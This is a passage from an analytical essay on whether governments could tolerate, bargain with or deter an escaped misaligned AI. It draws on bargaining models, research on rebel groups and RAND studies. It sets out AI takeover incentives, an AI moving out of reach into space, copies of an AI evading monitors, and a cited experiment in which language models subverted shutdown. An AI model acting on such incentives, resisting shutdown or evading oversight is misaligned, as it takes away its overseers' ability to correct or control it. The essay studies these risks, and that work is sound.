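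This AI wants safety from shutdown as its concession. If p were zero, the limit on C would be −1, so even a takeover without any cost would make the AI worse off. Even with a small risk of shutdown, the AI with γ at 0.99 would stay peaceful if fighting cost 20 units, as long as that risk stayed below about 0.27% per period.

Saklakov himself is more pessimistic. He concludes that a misaligned AI would almost always have an incentive to take over, and that humans who realised this would try to shut it down first. He thinks peace can be stable only if fighting would leave the AI worse off. But his own examples include misaligned AIs that would lose more than they gained by taking over. He also keeps p fixed while humans decide whether to attack, though he acknowledges that an AI expecting an attack would have more reason to fight. If the humans' decision determines p, expecting either peace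 or conflict could help bring it about. An AI that expected humans to leave it alone would have no reason to fight, so humans would have less reason to attack it.

They would still need a reason to leave it running. In Saklakov's model, the reason is that the AI is useful to them. An escaped AI might provide nothing useful, and then the government's only reason to leave it alone would be the damage and expense of removing it.

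The model assumes that takeover always succeeds, so it is a poor fit for an AI in the middle range of power. If a failed attempt meant destruction, then with γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were more than about 51%. An AI with a 20% chance would wait unless its risk of shutdown rose above about 4% per period.

Saklakov's AI also earns the same reward after a takeover as before, so it has no use for anything humans own. This makes it easier to satisfy than an AI with an insatiable goal. If a takeover doubled the reward, one that was sure to succeed would be worth 198 units before costs, compared with 100 for operating in complete safety under human control, so a guarantee against shutdown would not be enough.

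### A route off Earth

In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that Saklakov's AI has a third option besides submission and war. It could cooperate with humans while building an industrial base in space, and gradually move out of their reach. This would resemble the secession of an uninhabited province. Machines don't need air or a mild climate, and Mars has many of the raw materials they would need.

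An AI that could leave Earth would weigh war against cooperation differently from the AI in Saklakov's comparison. While it still depended on factories on Earth, it would lose more from a war and gain more from cooperating. As it moved its computers and power supply off Earth, its risk of being shut down would fall towards zero. Patience could make this AI more willing to wait, whereas it makes Saklakov's AI more willing to fight.

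Potapov presents this as a qualitative argument and doesn't claim that it would eliminate power-seeking or make an AI benevolent. He expects the project to take from several decades to a century, even with much better robots. Humans might be unable to commit to cooperating for that long, and the AI might be unable to show that it would not exploit a chance to take over. Distant robotic missions would also need looser supervision. Potapov argues that once the AI was independent, it would have less reason to turn on humans, since it would no longer need Earth or fear shutdown. How it treated people would still depend on its alignment.

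That reply is convincing for an AI that mainly wants safety, but one with an insatiable goal might want both Mars and Earth. It would depend on Earth's factories at first, but this would give it a reason to cooperate only if it could not seize them intact. And a government dealing with an escaped AI today could not offer it the space industry it would need, because that industry doesn't exist.

### What is known about present systems

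Nobody knows which of these goals a misaligned AI would have, or whether today's systems have goals that stay the same from one task to the next. Barnett has argued that GPT-4's general success at following instructions was better evidence than theoretical arguments about misaligned goals. AI agents have since exceeded their limits in several real incidents. These incidents weaken his case but don't show that any system has an insatiable goal.

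Potapov cites one experimental result on shutdown, a 2025 report by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish that some leading language models occasionally subverted shutdown mechanisms in simple test environments when they had not finished a task. Resistance to shutdown can therefore occur in practice, but a system that resists to finish its task might have a bounded goal, and permission to finish could satisfy it. The experiment doesn't show how much a system would want if it could acquire resources freely, or whether it would prefer a small, safe share to a gamble. The models tested are also more than a year old.

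Goldstein expects bargaining failures to be more likely because AI systems are hard to interpret. A government choosing a concession would face this problem, and it couldn't rely on asking the AI about its goals. A system with an insatiable goal would have reason to claim a modest one so that the government would leave it alone, while a system with a modest goal might exaggerate to get a larger share. With an 80% chance of winning, the bounded AI in the table would accept 8% of the resources. For an equally strong AI that always valued twice the resources twice as much, the same offer would be a tenth of what it expected to win by fighting.

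## Would an AI share any interest with the people around it?

An AI with an insatiable goal might still keep the peace if it needed people. Many armed groups depend on a population for support, which they may lose if they mistreat it. An AI has no such population, so any similar restraint would have to come from its dependence on people for what it needs to keep running.

### How a population restrains an armed group

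In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) asked why people might prefer a bandit who stays to one who moves on. His example was China in the 1920s, where warlords taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the proceeds. Most people in the territory of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently still preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

A roving bandit takes whatever he can because he has no stake in what happens after he leaves, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit controls a territory and expects to keep it, so he takes only part of what people produce, which leaves them a reason to produce more. He also gains by protecting them from murder and other thieves. Olson calls this stake in a society's output an encompassing interest, and it grows with the ruler's share. A ruler who collects a third of any increase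 in income will pay for a public good as long as the last dollar he spends raises total income by at least three dollars.

This argument doesn't depend on modest aims. Olson's bandit wants as much as he can get, and he limits taxes only because a higher rate would bring in less revenue. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Ranchers also slaughter cattle, so the comparison suggests that people would be protected only while they are useful.

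The bandit must also expect to stay long enough to gain from restraint. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last 30 years would collect 150 by leaving it alone, but one who expects to last 10 years would collect only 50, so he does better to seize it. An AI that expected a government to hunt it down next month would have a similar reason to seize what it could, even if it needed a working economy in the long run. A promise of tolerance that officials could withdraw at any time might not change its behaviour much.

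Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits. Both held power for decades while millions of their subjects died of famine. An AI might fit Olson's assumption better than they did if it cared a great deal about output. But if people stood in the way of its goal, it could accept some loss of output to get rid of them.

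Some armed groups already have little need for civilians. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein compared rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Uganda's National Resistance Army began with few resources, relied on villagers for food and set up village councils. Renamo, in Mozambique, had the backing of Rhodesia and later South Africa, and became notorious for attacking civilians. Weinstein attributes the difference largely to recruitment. A group with money attracts people who join for the money and are hard to discipline, while a poor group has to attract people who believe in its cause. Recruitment has no obvious counterpart in AI. But a group that gets its weapons and pay from abroad, or from a mine or a drug trade, also loses less when it drives farmers away.

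A group that depends on people may still treat them badly, because it can try to get their help through terror. Peru's Shining Path had no foreign patron and needed the support of peasants, yet it killed 69 people in and around Lucanamarca in April 1983 after villagers there had turned against it. Peru's truth commission later held Shining Path responsible for about 54% of the deaths reported to it.

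Ana Arjona's *Rebelocracy* (2016), a study of civilian life under armed groups in Colombia, supports Olson's point that it matters whether a group expects to stay. Groups with long time horizons usually established some kind of order, while those fighting a rival for control of an area often did not. Where residents had effective local institutions that they considered legitimate, they could resist together, and the armed group tended to limit itself to security and taxes. Where those institutions were weak, the group usually took over much more of local life.

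### What an AI needs from people

An AI's most immediate need is electricity. A few thousand advanced AI processors and their cooling draw several megawatts, roughly as much as a few thousand American homes. Power stations need fuel, maintenance and staff, and if the supply failed, an AI would have little time to find another source.

An AI cut off from new chips could probably run for years, with its capacity shrinking as processors failed. To replace them, it would need one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Until robots can replace broken parts and repair cooling systems, an AI would also need people to do that work, though it could pay them or perhaps trick them into it. Because chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers, an AI that planned decades ahead would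 need a large part of the economy to keep working.

An AI's independence is the share of its output it could still produce if humans stopped cooperating, and it is lower over longer periods. An AI on machines that are already running might be almost fully independent for an hour, but with present technology its independence over ten years would be close to zero. Nobody has measured this for an escaped system.

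These needs give people less influence than a constituency has over an armed group. Villagers usually know when they are feeding rebels, and can refuse or inform the army. The engineers at a power station don't know which of their customers is an escaped AI, and they can't cut it off without cutting off everyone else on the line. A small AI would also have a very small encompassing interest. It would need the grid that served its own machines, but might lose nothing if a hospital system or a bank elsewhere collapsed.

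Dependence weakens some of the AI's threats. In the earlier example, an escaped system offered not to disrupt a power grid if the government left it alone. If its copies ran on that grid, carrying out the threat would shut them down too, unless it had generators or machines elsewhere. A threat against a payments network would be more believable, because the AI might manage longer without one.

### When trade leaves both sides better off

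In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) models how much people gain from an AI's dependence on them. He treats all AI systems as one side and humanity as the other. The two sides divide resources worth 1, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting 1 − x.

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where e is about 2.718, x is the human share of resources, and s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can do as well as before with a smaller share, h, which equals 1/s. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, humans need a share of only 0.2.

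The AI's output depends on three more quantities. Its capability, κ, is the output it gets towards its own goal from each unit of resources. The threshold m is the share humans must have to keep up the work, institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output, from 0 to 1, that it can still produce if humans get less than m. It therefore produces κ(1 − x) if humans get at least m, and θκ(1 − x) if they get less.

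Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it took everything and did without them, it would produce θκ. If it left them a share x that was at least m, it would produce κ(1 − x), which is more only when x is below 1 − θ. Humans come out ahead only when x is above h. A share that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(h, m),

where max(h, m) is the larger of the two shares. With h at 0.2, and m no higher than that, trade can work only if independence is below 0.8. At an independence of 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 would benefit both sides. At 0.9, the AI would give humans at most 0.1, which would reduce their payoff from 0.63 to about 0.39. If it took 0.3 of the resources to sustain human work, the limit on independence would fall to 0.7.

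Capability doesn't appear in this condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without human help. However capable an AI is, it has a reason to pay people only if they are useful to it, for example because it can't make its own chips. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, which seems likely if robots improve too.

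Some evidence from biology supports the idea that help lasts only as long as it is needed. Mitochondria have survived inside larger cells for well over a billion years, but one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost them after it acquired another way to do an essential job. Mohseni also cites the disappearance of most horses and mules in the United States after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike those animals, though, people can bargain or resist.

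Even when the condition holds, humans may not get a share that leaves them better off. In Mohseni's model, the two sides bargain, and the result depends on the AI's bargaining power and on what each side would have if talks failed. An AI with very strong bargaining power would give humans just enough to keep them working or to match what they would get without an agreement, whichever is more. If humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff when talks failed, and 0.05 of the resources would sustain their work, such an AI would leave them with the other half, a payoff of about 0.32, even if it couldn't produce anything without them. Trade could have benefited both sides in 62% of the 16,384 combinations of parameter values Mohseni tested, but the agreement did so in only 37%. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

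People who supply an AI also have to be hard to replace. If several identical groups can provide what it needs, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement. This resembles Arjona's finding that communities restrained armed groups better when they could act together. Many companies rent out servers, so an escaped AI could go elsewhere if one refused. The very few companies that make advanced chips would have far more influence, but the benefit would go to whoever controlled the chips and might not reach anyone else. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, the 5% of the population that controls what the AI needs does better than before AI even at an independence of 0.92. The rest of the population needs the AI to care about them at a much earlier stage, partly because Mohseni gives them less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

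Humans can also get a share by threatening to do damage. Let L be the loss they could impose on the AI if talks failed, as a fraction of what it would produce with all the resources and full human help. The AI would accept a share for humans of up to about 1 − θ + L. If the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), that maximum is about L, so humans who need a share of 0.2 must be able to destroy more than 0.2 of the AI's output. The ability to destroy 30 units of output would be enough against an AI that produced 100 units but far too little against one that produced 1,000.

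An AI that gave in to such a threat would be better off if humans didn't exist, so Mohseni doesn't count the result as mutualism, his term for a relationship that leaves both sides better off than they would be without the other. That distinction matters less to a government considering tolerance, because it has to compare an agreement with the war it would otherwise fight, while Mohseni compares it with life before AI. The state in the earlier example would have accepted 0.71 of the prize, though it would have preferred that nobody dispute any of it. When Mohseni calls mutualism unstable, he means that it stops benefiting humans as AI grows more capable, but even then either side might prefer a bad agreement to a fight.

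### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans can't do it enough damage to protect their share, only the AI's own concern for them could protect it. Mohseni represents this concern with a number α between 0 and 1, which is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff. It gives the remaining 1 − α to its own output, so at α = 0 it cares only about its goal and at α = 1 only about people.

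Leaving humans the share they need reduces the AI's output by κh. In return, they keep their old payoff b, which is about 0.63. The AI comes out ahead by its own standards only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κh, which means that α must be greater than

κh ÷ (κh + b).

The middle column of the table gives this minimum for a needed share of 0.2. The minimum applies however the two sides bargain. The last column gives the requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power, calculated from Mohseni's formula for that case.

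| Capability κ | Minimum care, however they bargain | Care required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The value of α depends on the units used for the AI's output and the human payoff, and nobody knows how to compare the two. The figure of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean an AI would have to be 97% aligned by some general standard, and Mohseni relies on the trend instead. The more an AI can do with a given amount of land or energy, the more it gives up by leaving that amount to people.

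The trend towards 1 requires insatiable goals. Mohseni assumes that, as capability rises, the value of extra resources to the AI grows without limit relative to their value to people. An AI with a bounded goal wouldn't fit this assumption. When he repeated his calculations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, the share of combinations that required an α of 0.9 or more fell from about 42% to zero.

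Economic growth could also keep the requirement down. If resources in human hands became more productive as fast as the AI became more capable, people would need an ever smaller share. With both at 100, humans would need only 0.01 of the resources, and the figure in the last column would be about 0.73 instead of 0.98. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it could last long, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only so far. That seems right for a population on Earth, though what people need to survive is small compared with what they use now.

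An AI might also leave people alone because it can get what it wants elsewhere. Barnett has argued that an AI with no need of humans has less reason to harm them, and Mohseni agrees that humans would then keep what they had before. He adds that an AI could make people worse off without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and energy. That is a distant problem for a government deciding whether to tolerate a small escaped system, but it would become serious if the system grew.

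A caring AI may not remain typical, either. Mohseni supposes that versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A version that leaves humans 20% of its resources keeps 80%, while one that leaves them nothing keeps everything unless monitors catch it. If monitors catch the uncaring version half the time, they must take away more than 40% of its resources each time to stop it from spreading faster than the caring one. This could work inside a company that controls which models it runs. It would be much harder with a system that copied itself on machines no human was watching. If the monitors were AIs of the same kind, they would catch fewer uncaring versions as more of the monitors became uncaring.

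### Giving an AI the right to trade

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have also proposed making peace more valuable to an AI by letting systems with broadly human abilities make contracts, own property and sue for harm (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*). Corporations already have these rights, and people can grant them without believing that corporations are conscious.

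Their argument begins with a game in which humans and an AI each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each side.

| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI expects humans to leave it alone, attacking gets it 5,000 instead of 3,000. If it expects them to attack, attacking gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. Humans face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. Fearon's model gives a more hopeful result because the two sides can make an offer before they fight, and because a surprise attack is less rewarding.

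Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes people and AI into this game. An AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company has strong reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals only partly overlap with its own. The AI then has reason to resist, which makes humans more determined to stop it. Threatening further punishment would do little to deter the AI, since it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

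They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help, and their objection applies directly to tolerance, which gives an AI something very similar. Humans cannot credibly promise to keep respecting the right once AI becomes more capable. The right is also roughly zero-sum, because humans lose about as much as the AI gains in security. Whether peace follows therefore depends heavily on how much each side has to gain or lose in the first place.

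Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Humans might supply computing power, for example, in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Salib and Goldstein have in mind billions of small exchanges that courts can enforce, each of which makes the next one worth waiting for, rather than a grand contract in which each side agrees not to destroy the other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. In the game above, expecting trade worth more than 2,000 to each side would make lasting peace better than a successful attack. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would also need to expect peace from the other.

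Salib and Goldstein's game also assumes that the winner loses nothing by destroying the other side. Suppose each side already depended on the other, so that winning was worth 2,500 rather than 5,000. An AI that defeated humans would have nobody to repair its machines, and humans who destroyed the AI would lose a system that ran much of their economy. Peace, at 3,000, would then be worth more than a successful attack, even without any new trade. But each side would stay peaceful only if it thought the other's chance of attacking was below one third.

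For peace to hold, each side must depend on the other. If the AI could still get 4,000 by winning, it would attack no matter what it expected humans to do, and humans who understood this would attack too. A new AI that relied on its developer's servers and engineers might have good reason to keep the peace, then lose that reason as it became self-sufficient. A company might be more cautious than a government about destroying its own AI, because it could then lose its business to a rival. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make peace look easier or harder.

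Rights would also give the AI something to lose. A court can fine a system that owns property, but the threat of a fine would not deter one that owns nothing and expects to be shut down. If an escaped AI preferred a legal income to theft, as Barnett's argument suggests it might, its activities would be easier to track. But a government would have to consider that if a system won these rights by threatening a payments network, others might try the same thing.

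Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal wouldn't remove the danger, and they exclude the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni likewise argues that contract and property rights support peaceful trade only while an AI expects to gain more from continuing to trade than from taking what it wants, and that the gains from trade disappear as it stops needing people. For the law to protect people after that, someone would have to enforce it against a stronger party. That would take either another AI, whose own concern for people would then matter, or a constraint built into the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

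The main disagreement is over how long trade with people would remain worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein think it could last well after AI surpassed humans at every task, because of comparative advantage. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs shouldn't spend that hour on work that a person would do for $20, even if it could do that work better. Mohseni accepts that this might keep independence below 1, but that alone wouldn't be enough for people. If their work accounted for 5% of the AI's output, its independence would be 0.95 and it would give them at most 0.05 of the resources. Humans who needed 0.2 would be worse off than before, and would break even only if AI had made their resources 20 times as productive. Noah Smith, an economics writer who also relies on comparative advantage, acknowledges that if energy can be turned into more computing, an AI's owner might gain more by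 using it for that than by keeping people fed.

Salib and Goldstein also note that countries that trade heavily with each other tend to avoid war. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Each still needed the other's goods, so trade can fail to keep the peace even while both sides depend on it.

### Fighting without civilians, cities or borders

A state that tolerates an armed group usually still fights it somewhat, and the arrangement lasts because both sides limit the fighting. Goldstein argues that humans and AI would find this much harder. In his model, both sides do better in a limited war than in a total one, but each wants to fight without limits if it expects the other to. With his illustrative payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too.

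People often solve problems like this without talking, by settling on an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. A coastline is a good place for an army to stop because everyone can see where it is, and crossing the water clearly signals that the old limits no longer apply. The lines between soldiers and civilians, and between nuclear and conventional weapons, work similarly. They hold best when both sides have something comparable at stake, so that a country that spares its enemy's cities can hope the enemy will spare its own.

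An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could agree to spare. Any copy might be able to take part in an attack, so humans would have no obvious group of non-combatants to protect in exchange for their own safety. Germs can't harm software, so the usual distinctions between weapons might matter little to an AI. Data centres are often in or near cities, so an attack on the AI could kill people without doing comparable harm to the AI's side. Even simple reciprocity is difficult when neither side can tell what would count as an equivalent response.

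Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems separate. Governments could publish a list that matched each human city to a group of computers they would strike if the AI attacked that city, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. Humans could also give AI systems a physical territory, such as Antarctica, so that any conflict would have a border. These measures would be hard to arrange with a system that had already escaped, and the list would be useless if the AI could move its copies before anyone struck them.

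But states also hold back for reasons other than reciprocity. Insurgents often have no cities of their own, yet some governments still limit the force they use against them because of their own laws, public opinion or fear of killing their own citizens. Those reasons would also apply to an attack on a data centre in the middle of a city, but they wouldn't restrain the AI.

A rule that the AI must stay inside one data centre would be clearer than a limit of 5,000 processors, because a single copy elsewhere would break it, whereas 5,001 processors looks much like 5,000. Some focal points might also come from interests the two sides share. Leaving the power grid alone would be another natural limit as long as both sides needed the grid, but an AI with its own power supply could attack it without harming itself.

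## Could force deter an AI that has no leader to kill?

If an AI no longer needed people, a government could still try to hold it to a bargain with threats. A government can threaten an armed group's leaders, but an AI made of many copies may have no leader. This seems to give the AI a large advantage, though its size depends on how much losing leaders weakens armed groups, and the best-known studies disagree about that.

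### Does killing leaders work?

Researchers call killing or capturing an organisation's leaders decapitation. *When Heads Roll* (2009), by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, covers 298 cases across 96 organisations between 1945 and 2004. Jordan asked whether each organisation survived for more than two years afterwards. She concluded that decapitation was ineffective and often prolonged a group's life. Religious groups collapsed in 17% of cases when they lost a leader this way, compared with 33% when they did not. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that the organisations became more resilient as they grew and aged.

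This comparison can mislead because governments choose which groups to target. They probably put the most effort into the groups that worry them most, and those groups may be the most likely to survive whatever happens to their leaders.

Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts to remove top insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts from 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. If a leader happens to leave a house an hour before a raid, his group is probably much like one whose leader stayed. Johnston also found that the usual predictors of success in counterinsurgency generally didn't predict which attempts would work. After a successful attempt, the war was more likely to end, the government was more likely to win, and insurgents attacked less often and with less intense violence. Johnston still considers decapitation one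 useful part of a campaign and "not a silver bullet".

Johnston's method has a possible weakness. He points out that a leader's own followers sometimes supply the intelligence that governments use to find him. A group with informers that close to the top may already be falling apart, so attempts may succeed more often against groups that were about to lose anyway.

In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price (2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and measured how long they lasted. Groups that lost a leader ended at a significantly higher rate. Price objects to Jordan's two-year limit, comparing it to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. He estimates that losing a leader has the strongest effect in a group's first years, and that this effect fades by about the group's twentieth year.

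These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A group can survive for two years and still be weaker, and both Jordan and Price find that older groups cope better. According to a 2023 NDU Press review of Jordan's 2019 book, Hamas's leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, helped by a well-structured bureaucracy, social services and community support. In spring 2004 Israel killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and his successor in Gaza within a month, and Hamas won an election less than two years later. Threats against leaders are therefore probably most useful against young groups that depend on one person, but many of the groups that governments end up tolerating are older and better organised.

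These studies record what happened after a government removed a leader. They don't directly measure deterrence, which depends on whether leaders change their behaviour to avoid being removed. Leaders might fear being killed even if their groups would easily survive, and a tactic that weakens groups might not frighten their leaders.

### Threatening a system made of copies

Price argues that removing an organisation's leaders can work only if they matter to it and are hard to replace. One copy of an AI among a thousand meets neither condition, since any other copy can do its work and a spare machine can run a replacement. But the system might have other weak points, such as a single account that pays for its servers, one copy that assigns work to the rest, or a few places that store the whole program.

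Suppose a government had a 99% chance of finding and disabling each copy of the AI, independently of the others. If there were 100 copies, it would have a 37% chance of eliminating them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000, and a single survivor might be able to start again. In practice the government could do much better or worse. Copies that run the same software may share the same flaws, so a method that finds one might find them all. But the AI could keep a few copies switched off and hidden, where a search for active programs would miss them.

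A government doesn't need to eliminate every copy to deter an AI, though. In the example with 1,000 copies, an attack would leave ten on average, so the AI would lose 99% of its capacity, at least until it could copy itself again. An AI that needed computing power to pursue its goal might keep to a bargain to avoid that loss. The same threat would hardly affect an AI that cared only about at least one copy surviving. In either case, threatening a single copy would achieve little, so the government would have to threaten the whole system's computing power or something else the AI valued.

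### What a government could do

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer looks at three responses that might have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

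The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the effect on the AI would be very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could spare many of the AI's processors while wrecking electricity supplies that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

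Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but it would leave the existing copies in place. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The government could disrupt the system that networks use to tell one another where to send data. It would need control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States.
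- It could disable the root servers of the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. This is more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored records would keep most of the system working for about a day, however, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly.
- It could physically disconnect the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables. That would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic connections and companies' private networks would still work.

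Any of these could do serious harm if it succeeded, because financial systems, public safety services and much critical infrastructure rely on the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up processing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. Others would hunt for the AI and delete it. He thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. The programs hunting the AI could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for machines. But a program independent enough to beat the rogue AI might also be too independent for people to control.

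Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. He leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade it, and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. His paper is therefore better evidence on how hard such an AI would be to destroy than on whether it could be deterred.

It does show why some threats would be hard to believe. Suppose a government allowed an AI to use 5,000 processors and then found it using 6,000. The government would be very unlikely to disconnect the country's banks over this, and the AI could work that out. A threat deters an AI only if people would be willing to carry it out. A government would need smaller punishments, like the limited force that states use to contain armed groups. It could close server accounts or seize the machines in one building, but only if it knew where at least some of the copies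 were.

### How officials reacted in an exercise

The closest thing to a test of how a government would respond is a set of exercises that RAND ran in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with 11 to 14 participants playing senior American officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

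The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

In all four runs, participants wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to understand the AI's motivations and psychology so they could communicate with it. Smith and colleagues report no proposal to negotiate a settlement or leave the AI alone.

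This is only weak evidence that officials would reject tolerance. The AI in the scenario had killed people and never communicated, so participants had no offer to consider, and they had two hours for the whole exercise. A scenario in which the AI had done less harm and offered to stay within a limit would be a better test. The result does suggest that tolerance isn't the first thing that occurs to people in this position, and an AI that wanted to be tolerated might have to make its offer before anyone was hurt.

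### Who could make a promise for the copies?

If an AI made an offer, officials would have to know whether the copy they were talking to could commit the other copies to it. Armed groups often rely on their leaders for this. A government can threaten a leader, but that leader may also be the only person who can get the group's members to follow a deal.

In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman defined a spoiler as a leader or party that sees a negotiated peace as a threat to its power, interests or worldview, and uses violence to undermine it. Some spoilers have limited aims, greedy ones demand more or less depending on the losses and risks they face, and total spoilers want complete power and won't compromise. Stedman also asked whether the resistance to peace came from the leader or the followers. If it comes mainly from the leader, a change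 of leader may make a settlement possible.

Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, went back to war after losing the first round of the 1992 presidential election. The army killed him in February 2002, and his remaining commanders signed a ceasefire about six weeks later. Killing Savimbi helped end the war because he had been a major obstacle to peace and UNITA still had commanders whose orders its soldiers would follow.

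A captured leader may still be able to negotiate. Abimael Guzmán, the leader of Peru's Shining Path, called for peace talks from prison in 1993, the year after his capture. Many of his followers stopped fighting, but one faction carried on. Abdullah Öcalan of the Kurdistan Workers' Party had more success. After Turkey captured him in 1999, he told his fighters to withdraw from the country, and most obeyed, although the conflict resumed in 2004. In 2025 he called on the party to disband, and it announced that it would. Johnston cites both captures as evidence that decapitation can work, but killing either man would have removed someone who could ask his followers to stop.

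An AI made of identical copies might keep a deal more consistently than an armed group with rival factions. If every copy runs the same program, one copy's decision to accept an offer is good evidence that the others would too. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to capture versions of the AI and study them. They could learn more about the other copies from a captured one than they could learn about a guerrilla's comrades from a captured guerrilla, unless the copy behaved differently when it knew it was being studied.

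But copies of the same program can make different choices if they have different tasks or information. One might have a task that needs more processors than the deal allows, while another might have seen a false report that the government had started an attack. Their choices can also differ by chance, because AI systems often choose their responses partly at random.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking the deal in a given month. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will break it that month. If they always make the same choice, the chance is only 0.1%, but then all 1,000 break it at once. The government might prefer the lower risk, but it could get less warning. A divided armed group may give warning when a small faction attacks early or an informer reveals what the others are planning.

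Copies may not stay identical either. Someone could obtain the program and retrain it, or the AI could retrain some copies for a particular job and accidentally change their goals. Copies that keep records of their work would also build up different memories.

Mohseni's argument that uncaring versions of an AI can outgrow caring ones also gives a reason to expect copies that break a deal to multiply. He doesn't apply it to a negotiated limit, so what follows is an inference from his result. Let x be the share of its resources that a copy gives up by obeying the limit, q the chance that monitors catch a violator in each round, and σ the fraction of a violator's resources they then take away. Violators spread if

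σq < x.

If x is 10%, q is 15% and σ is one half, violators lose 7.5% of their resources on average. Compliant copies lose 10%, so violators spread.

Enforcement that is too weak to preserve a bargain could still make it last much longer, because violators might spread slowly. If one copy in a thousand were a violator at the start, violators would take about 250 rounds to become the majority, compared with about 66 without enforcement. If each round lasted a week, that would be nearly five years instead of about 15 months.

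An AI that wanted the bargain to continue could also police its own copies, as Hamas sometimes restrained smaller groups in Gaza. It would probably be better at finding violators than human inspectors would be. But if some of the monitors were violators themselves, q would fall to q₀(1 − z) in Mohseni's model, where z is the share of copies that are violators and q₀ is the chance of catching one when nearly all the monitors are honest. If σq₀ is greater than x, there is a tipping point at

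z = 1 − x/(σq₀).

With x at 10%, q₀ at 40% and σ at one half, the tipping point is 50%. Violators die out if they start below that share and take over if they start above it. A few stray copies would then pose little danger to the deal, but a faulty update that turned most copies into violators could end it.

The result depends on copies keeping what they acquire. If a central part of the AI decided which copies got machines, breaking the limit wouldn't necessarily help a copy spread. A government could also negotiate with that central part or threaten it, so an AI might have to be more vulnerable to be able to guarantee a deal.

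### When another state shelters the AI

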